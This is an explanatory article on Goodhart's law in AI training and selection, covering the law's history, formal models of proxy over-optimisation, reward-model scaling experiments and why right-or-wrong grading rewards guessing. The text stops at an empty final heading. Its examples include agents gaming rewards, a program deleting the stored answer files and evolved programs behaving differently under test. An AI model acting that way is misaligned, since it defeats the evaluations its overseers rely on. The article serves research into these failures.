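# Goodhart's law in evolving AI systems: what happens when correct answers, persuasion or engagement is rewarded

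## Selection loops and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975 about central banks and the money supply. It now comes up often in artificial intelligence because so much of building an AI system consists of measuring it. Developers, or programs they run, produce many versions of a system, score each one and keep those with the highest scores. This works as long as high scores go with what the developers want. Otherwise, they keep versions that score well but don't do what they want.

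A *selection loop* produces variants, scores them, keeps or strengthens the ones that score best, and starts again from those. The *metric*, or score, determines which variants stay. The *evaluator*, or grader, assigns the score and can be a person, a program that runs tests or another AI model. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a variant's chance of staying. Keeping only the best variant in a thousand applies much more pressure than keeping the better half.

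Selection loops are older than AI, and breeders have long run them on horses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated animals on computers. It starts from the premise that evolution happens wherever copying, variation and selection come together, and does not depend on DNA or any other particular material.

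### Four places where the loop runs

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the loop changes a language model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. The model attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and an evaluator gives each attempt a reward. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly, making behaviour that came before a high reward more likely and behaviour that came before a low one less likely. The next batch of attempts starts from the shifted weights, so the loop preserves tendencies rather than individual attempts.

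Picking the best of *n* answers does not change the model's weights. The model answers the same question several times, say sixteen, an evaluator ranks the answers, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. The "start again" step is weak here because nothing carries over from one question to the next. But if the developers later train the model on the top-ranked answers, the procedure becomes close to RL.

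Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, computer programs, or the code of an AI agent (a model plus the software that lets it take actions). Some agents edit their own code. The search copies candidates, changes the copies and scores the results. Users call the score *fitness* because it sets how often a candidate gets copied. To evolve a steady gait for a legged robot, as Lehman and colleagues explain, one might measure how far the robot walks under each controller before it falls, then breed together the controllers that took it farthest.

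People run the slowest selection loop. A company trains several candidate models, compares them on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and with trial users, releases one, and builds the next generation on what worked. Customers then pay for some companies' models and drop others. Lehman and colleagues distinguish the breeder, who decides which animals reproduce, from nature, where organisms compete for limited resources with no explicit fitness function. A developer who selects models by their benchmark results acts like a breeder. A market is somewhere between the two, because nobody has written down a score but revenue and usage serve as one.

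### The metric and the goal

The *goal* is what the people running the loop want, and the metric stands in for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each possible state *s* of a system two values: its true value to the people in charge, *G(s)*, and its measured value, *M(s)*. Those people do not know enough about *G* to act on it directly, so they choose a threshold *c* and accept the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*.

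That rule does not use *G*. If the accepted states are also good, it is because *M* happened to carry information about *G*. How much of that information remains as *c* increases is a separate mathematical question.

Measuring the goal itself can be too expensive, too slow or impossible. A panel of doctors could judge a model's medical answers, but training needs far more scores than any panel could supply. Lehman and colleagues note that physics simulations often run much faster than real time, so a researcher who scores simulated robots can get through many more generations than one who builds each robot and watches it walk. Some goals can't be measured directly at all, such as whether an explanation is honest or whether advice will turn out to have been good for someone in five years. In those cases, the evaluator can record whether the listener liked the answer.

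Developers therefore often have good reason to use a metric. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants a system to do, so developers frequently end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They added that this often works well. People choose a metric because it has tracked the goal so far, but that correlation may not continue.

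### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart ran into the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to target the quantity of money. There are several ways to measure that quantity, and each country tended to choose the measure that had shown the most stable relationship with national income until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

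Some of this breakdown was to be expected after an oil shock and a property boom and bust. But Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that it seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed a law to describe this: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

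Goodhart has called the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it, though some people cite it as if it were a law of physics. He later explained that when the authorities change how they control something, the people under control have a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities also like to show that they have met their targets, so they may ignore it when they notice somebody gaming the figures.

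The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Strathern was restating a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her wording is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned a statistical relationship between two quantities. It covers anything that someone can count and reward, such as exam results or hospital waiting times.

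Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, independently arrived at a similar law. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first and Goodhart second. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

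Campbell's version includes a second kind of damage that is easy to miss in the other two. The Texarkana scores became a poor measure of what the children knew, which is Goodhart's point, but the children also got worse teaching. A selection loop can do both kinds of damage to an AI system, since the score that has stopped being informative also shapes the system.

Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) modelled a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and then makes the formula public. The people it scores, such as applicants for credit, can alter their own data at some cost, and they gain most by altering whatever carries the most weight in the formula. If the statistician keeps using the formula unchanged, its predictions are too high. A statistician who knows what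 the manipulation costs can correct for it, but people still put effort into manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

In that model, the people who game the formula understand it and act in their own interest, as do Campbell's contractors. The history of AI shows that Goodhart's law can also apply when no one deliberately games the measure.

### Falling creatures and a boat on fire

Lehman and colleagues retell a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and movements controlled by small neural networks. His goal was locomotion on land, perhaps with clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle. His metric was a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The highest-scoring creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some added a somersault to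 travel farther. Sims had to change the simulation so that each creature used up the energy in its starting posture before its movement was scored.

A better metric does not always fix the problem. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height of the block that had started out lowest, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Creatures with scores almost ten times better soon evolved. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and raised its foot by swinging it into the air as it toppled head first, without jumping.

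The same thing happens with software. GenProg repairs other programs by evolution, and it scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

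These are anecdotes that the editors picked from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they don't show how often a metric fails in this way. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in their field. They also report that GenProg often works, and that in the cases they describe, revising the metric or banning certain behaviour eventually led to programs that did what they should.

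In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The metric was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. According to OpenAI, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

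DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points were a reward along the way, which designers add because a system learns very slowly if it is rewarded only at the finishing line. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, and here they made circling the best strategy under the metric.

The usual name for this is *reward hacking*, which means raising the metric in a way that does not serve the goal. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. That seems likely, since anyone who looked at the screen could see the problem. But human feedback replaces one metric with another, what a person thinks after watching, and it helps only where the person can recognize the problem.

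### No intention required

Some of Sims's creatures happened to be a little taller than others. The taller ones covered more ground as they fell, so the selection loop made more copies of them. After enough generations, the result looked planned, although the creatures had no idea that anyone was measuring their speed. Researchers describe such results with words like "hacking", "cheat" and "loophole", which misleadingly suggest intent.

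In another GenProg experiment, the metric compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran. Because there was nothing left to compare against, the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers, including those that had done nothing unusual.

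The case that looks most like deceit comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then started to rise again. The test environment gave every program the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

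Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones. That helped, but the test now favored programs that performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random, so a fair share of them passed and spread. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that was about to outpace its ancestors. These programs were short pieces of code that could seem to be playing dead during the test because it had deleted the ones that behaved otherwise.

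A model that can reason about its evaluator may also look for exploits on purpose, and then they will turn up sooner, but selection can favor exploits even when the model isn't looking for them. Suppose that one in fifty of a model's answers has an accidental feature that earns it top marks without making it any better, and that such an answer always beats the rest. A user who receives a single answer has a 2 percent chance of getting one of these. If an evaluator picks the best of ten, the chance rises to about 18 percent, and with the best of a hundred it rises to about 87 percent, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

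## Why the score and the goal come apart

A selection loop spreads a trait only if variants with that trait tend to score higher. The population geneticist George Price gave this idea a general form in 1970, in what biologists now call the Price equation. Give each variant an amount *z* of some trait and a fitness *w*, the number of copies it leaves. Selection then changes the average of *z* by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*)

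This is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, which is a variant's fitness divided by the average fitness *w̄*. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The full equation has a second term for changes during copying. That term matters when AI systems help design their successors, but the first term is enough for a single round of scoring.

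In a selection loop, the score determines fitness. Selection raises the average level of a trait such as honesty only as far as variants with more of it score higher, no matter how much the developers care about it. If honesty is unrelated to the score, its average changes only by chance. If the correlation is slightly negative, strong selection can still lower honesty a lot. For example, if honesty and the score have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.2, keeping the top 1 percent of variants by score lowers average honesty by about half a standard deviation in one round.

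### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores a large number of variants of a model, and

score = quality + exploit

Quality is what the developer wants. Exploit is anything else that raises the score, such as a confident tone or a trick that gets past the tests. The two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the top 1 percent by score.

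The top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If exploit also has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the kept variants score 3.77 on average. Quality and exploit each account for half of the score's variance, so each rises by half of that, about 1.88. The Price equation gives the same number. Each kept variant has a relative fitness of 100 and every other variant has 0, so the covariance is the average quality of the kept variants minus the average quality of all variants.

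If exploit varies more, with a standard deviation of 2, the developer sees the kept variants' average score rise to 5.96, but those variants are worse than before. Quality now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so it contributes only a fifth of the 5.96, about 1.19. Exploit contributes the other 4.77.

So far, exploit has had no effect on true value. If each unit of exploit instead reduces true value by half a unit, then value = quality − ½ exploit, and the results are as follows.

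| Average change among the top 1 percent | Exploit's standard deviation is 1 | Exploit's standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | +3.77 | +5.96 |
| Quality | +1.88 | +1.19 |
| Exploit | +1.88 | +4.77 |
| Value, if exploit costs half a unit | +0.94 | −1.19 |

The sign of the last row depends on the covariance of value with the score, which is 1 minus half of exploit's variance, or +½ in the first column and −1 in the second. So in the second column the score was a bad guide from the start. A developer who had measured true value in a random sample before selecting anything would have found that it fell as the score rose (the correlation is −0.32). More selection pressure makes the loss bigger but does not cause it. With normal distributions like these, a score that is good for mild selection is also good for strong selection. People worry most about scores that are good for mild selection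 but bad for strong selection, and those cases require something this example lacks.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. All four can occur in the worked example.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the first column of the table without the cost. The score is quality plus unrelated noise, so the winners are partly good and partly lucky, and anyone who takes their average score of 3.77 for quality overestimates it by a factor of two. In *Embedded Agency* (2019) the example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The remedy there is Bayesian statistics, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. For normal variables with mean 0, a variant's expected quality is

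score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(exploit))

The developer should therefore halve every score in the first case and divide every score by five in the second. This corrects the estimates, but it shrinks all scores in the same proportion, so the same variants still score highest.

In *extremal* Goodhart, strong selection reaches a region where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose exploit has a standard deviation of 2, does no harm up to a value of 4, and ruins the variant above that. About 2 percent of variants exceed 4, so a developer who inspects thirty at random has an even chance of seeing none of them. But about three-quarters of the top 1 percent by score exceed 4. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. An evaluator trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.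 They had seen trained models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

In *causal* Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, the relationship between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on one may not change the other. Well-informed variants might write better answers and also longer ones, so length would be a fair sign of quality as long as nobody intervenes. If the developer then trains every variant to write at length, scores rise only because exploit rises. Quality doesn't improve, because length never produced it.

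In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent that knows about the score raises exploit on purpose. If the standard deviation is again 1 and one variant in a hundred adds 5 points to its own score, these variants take about three-quarters of the places in the top 1 percent, and average quality there drops from 1.88 to about 0.74. Halving the scores no longer gives the right estimate, because that correction depends on exploit being random noise.

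### Heavy tails

With normal distributions, stricter selection keeps raising quality. If exploit has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't reduce quality, keeping the top-scoring variant in a million raises quality by about 3.5, compared with 1.88 for the top one in a hundred. This works because a normal distribution has a *light tail*. Very large values of exploit are so rare that a variant with a very high score almost always has high quality too.

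In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so very large values still occasionally occur. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, usually just one of them is very large. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from a very large exploit combined with ordinary quality.

The effect is large in the worked example if exploit keeps its standard deviation of 1 but has a power-law tail, in which doubling *x* cuts the chance of exceeding it to an eighth. Keeping the top 10 percent of variants then raises quality by about 1.2, nearly as much as in the normal case. Keeping the top 1 percent raises it by only about 0.6, and keeping one in a million by less than 0.03. The developer loses almost all of the benefit by selecting too strictly, even though exploit does no harm in itself.

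El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, which plays the part of exploit, and they mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Their results show when more selection helps, when it is useless and when it harms:

- If goal and error are both normal, more selection keeps helping. The correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers does go to zero, but extremely slowly.
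- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, more selection becomes useless past a certain point. An exponential error that has cleared a bar exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high the bar was. Among the top scorers, a higher score is then no sign of a better variant.
- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, more selection eventually harms. The average goal rises, falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection at all.
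- If both follow power laws, the relative thickness of the tails matters. When the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so the measure gets better the harder one selects on it.

The third case, in which errors follow a power law, gives a rule of thumb for how strictly to select. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell whether these limits apply, because they also depend on how the errors are distributed.

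Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general versions. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average true value of everything above a score threshold falls back to the starting average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without bound. They also studied a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. The usual measure of that distance is *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each output. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalty can fail completely, because a model can reach any average reward at almost no penalty by behaving almost exactly as before and very rarely producing an output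 with an extremely high reward.

Selection can also leave the goal worse than it was at the start if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Selecting hard enough on that measure drives the expected goal to minus infinity. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found another case, in which the largest errors go with the worst outcomes and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which variants are in the tail as well as how heavy it is.

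Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the scores given by two *reward models*, which are models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They gave the models tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a language model, and plotted the scores. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but one, for random text that no sensible model would write, was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, since a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error. But their good-news theorems also require the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. They also think future reward models might have heavier tails.

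El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender has already shown them, and gave the developer a test that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn recommenders, the test result and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most developers would be happy with. But the recommender with the best test result had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. This is a toy model with made-up numbers, and they don't treat it as evidence about real platforms. It does show that even with a correlation of 0.8, a developer who chooses the recommender with the best test result can end up with one that satisfies the user far less than the best available.

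### What the score leaves out

A score can also go wrong by leaving out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with *L* attributes, where a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

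The robot keeps taking resources from the unmentioned attributes because it gains nothing from them. If it settles into a final state, each of these attributes will be at its lowest possible value. This might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the exact conditions under which it is not. The main condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit as it grows. The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete objective, however well chosen, eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

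Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put the first two in the objective because they are easier to measure. Overall utility goes up for a while, levels off and then drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes, and each time utility ended below its starting point.

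The result depends on a fixed objective and unlimited optimisation. It doesn't show how soon the decline begins, and a developer who stops early may keep all of the initial gain.

#### When is a proxy safe at any level of optimisation?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a developer can improve a proxy score without risking a lower true reward. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score can't lower the true reward.

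Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never goes with a worse result. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it achieves less. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details without becoming hackable as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains.

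This works because the robot has only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can involve chance, the only unhackable proxies are useless ones that score all policies the same and perfect ones that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies, one that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Given any other policy, each reward has a coin weight at which this mixture scores the same as that policy. If the two rewards needed different weights, a mixture with a weight in between would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair would be hackable. The weights must therefore match for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

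The result also holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding the condition that the policies must differ in more than one direction in how often they visit each state and take each action.

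A language model chooses its words with probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so the negative result applies to it more naturally than the positive one. But a hackable score is not necessarily harmful. In the worked example, the score is hackable because a variant with quality 0 and exploit 2 outscores one with quality 1 and exploit 0, yet selecting on it still raises quality by 1.88. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that no training process would ever find, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

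*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to what a developer wants to know. By this standard the first column of the table is fine, but the score in the second column should never have been a target, because its correlation with value was negative from the start.

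#### The argument from incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem with employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers who are paid for measurable tasks put less effort into the ones that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. They treat the evaluation as an incomplete contract, meaning one that can't specify everything the employer wants. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

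- Good work has several dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the agent cares partly about the evaluation and partly about the true goal. It follows that the agent puts less effort than would be ideal into the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover, and the overall result is worse than the ideal.

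The resulting loss can be small. Suppose accuracy and polish matter equally, but the evaluation covers only polish. Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true goal, and that quality in each dimension grows with the square root of effort. The ideal is to divide effort evenly. The agent puts 80 percent into polish and 20 percent into accuracy, yet the total value is only about 5 percent below the ideal. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable, and under their assumptions some distortion is inevitable. But their theorem compares the agent with a perfect one, so it doesn't show that the distortion is large or that training on the evaluation leaves people worse off than no training.

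A fifth assumption, made by Wang and Huang, is that each tool an agent uses adds a dimension of quality. They assume that some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools does too, since using one tool's output in another can go wrong in new ways. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. But this share counts all dimensions equally, and many of the new ones may hardly matter.

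A score diverges from the goal when it omits some dimensions of the work or weights them wrongly, and a single overall judgment of the finished work can do this too. Wang and Huang instead object that a single number can steer the agent in only one direction. That objection seems weak, because in their own model the agent always maximises a single weighted sum, and a score that weighted every dimension properly would lead to the ideal division of effort.

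Wang and Huang also suggest that above some threshold of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort on making the evaluation worse, for instance by producing work that is harder to check. Near that threshold, a more capable agent could be less useful to the people who run it. Wang and Huang offer a partial argument for this conjecture and state that the proof is incomplete.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also link the danger to capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent receives a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and it knows its environment well enough to maximise that reward. They assume that almost any outcome such an agent might bring about for an arbitrary reward would be much worse for people than what they have now. Random behaviour is harmless in their model because an agent needs competence to do serious damage. Under these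 conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also show that an agent with the right limit on its capability is safe and produces valuable results. Most known examples of reward hacking are benign, as they note, so their argument for catastrophe rests on the model.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline in 2022, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Asking people for the true reward at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the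 gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For picking the best of *n* answers, the gold reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β d*)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). The KL divergence for the best of *n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

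They interpret *α* in terms of regressional Goodhart, since noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score. They attribute most of *β* to extremal Goodhart, as the model moves away from the kind of answers the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had smaller *β*, so the gold reward began to fall later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence only had the effect of stopping early, and did not increase the gold reward the model reached at a given distance.

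The "true" reward was itself a model, so the curves show how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how far the larger one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

Later experiments found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits those results well, though a simple quadratic in *d* fits about equally well. The experiments again used a model in place of people, measuring success by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

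Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons that the proxy learns from, *M*, between 600 and 300,000, and found that the best achievable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log *M*. In their theory, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The exact form is less certain, since for the smallest proxies log *M* fitted almost as well as its square root. They picked or reweighted the best answers that the original language model had already produced, and did not train a new model.

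### How far a proxy can be trusted

Majka and El-Mhamdi call it *benign Goodhart* when the score becomes less informative among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising. They proved that this happens if goal and error are jointly normal, even when they depend on each other, provided that the goal varies more than the error. Both columns of the table fail that condition once exploit has a cost, yet value still rises in the first column, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the normal case, the goal rises as long as its covariance with the score is positive, as the Price equation suggests.

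Developers can also keep a proxy useful by limiting what the robot changes or by updating the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves alone the attributes its objective doesn't mention, every gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. If the robot can't do it, a person can keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two remedies produces the best possible outcome in their model.

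Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation for reward models. If developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy *k* times during optimization, the final gold reward should increase by *β d* log *k*, assuming the constants stay the same. This reduces the loss from moving away from familiar answers, but not the loss from ordinary noise.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance where a given proxy will break down, and that there should therefore be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Aouad and colleagues do offer a way to choose a stopping point, which is to let the KL divergence grow no faster than in line with log *M*. But in their set-up every comparison comes from the true reward, sometimes with random noise, so the proxy goes wrong only because it was trained on too few of them. If the people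 who make the comparisons consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, the proxy will learn that preference, and more comparisons will reinforce it.

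## Rewarding correct answers

Many tasks have answers that a program, called a *checker*, can evaluate. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run a piece of code against its tests. A confident tone doesn't affect the checker's result, so rewarding correct answers looks much safer than rewarding answers that people like. In the standard version of this training, a language model works through a problem and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

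A model can still score well without achieving the goal. Even a perfect answer key leaves things out, such as whether the model knew the answer or guessed. An imperfect checker may also accept work that doesn't do the task, and then a model can earn the reward by exploiting the checker. These problems need separate fixes. Penalizing wrong answers can discourage guessing, but it won't stop a model from editing the tests, so the tests need protection too.

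### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called *hallucinations*.

Some hallucinations originate in *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model that has seen the date once or never has little basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could still teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think this training often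 fails to do so because of how people mark the tests they give models.

Suppose the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. A random guess at a birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, but a wrong guess loses no points.

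The gain from guessing adds up over a whole test. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits what it doesn't know scores 600, while the one that guesses scores about 700 and makes about 300 false statements. A selection loop that uses this score keeps the model that guesses.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower grade than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the nine also use a language model to decide whether a response matches the answer key, so a wrong answer may occasionally be marked correct.

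That is why Kalai and colleagues doubt that a special test for hallucinations would be enough. A single test can stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly", because no other test rewards that word. But a model that stops guessing scores higher on the hallucination test and lower on nearly all the others. Giving the model a search engine lets it answer more questions, but guessing still raises its expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

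The argument proves which strategy is best for a test-taker who knows the marking scheme. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination the scheme causes, and a model may never find the best strategy during training. Kalai and colleagues note that several kinds of later training have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The scoring rule works against that training but doesn't necessarily cancel its effect.

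### A penalty for wrong answers

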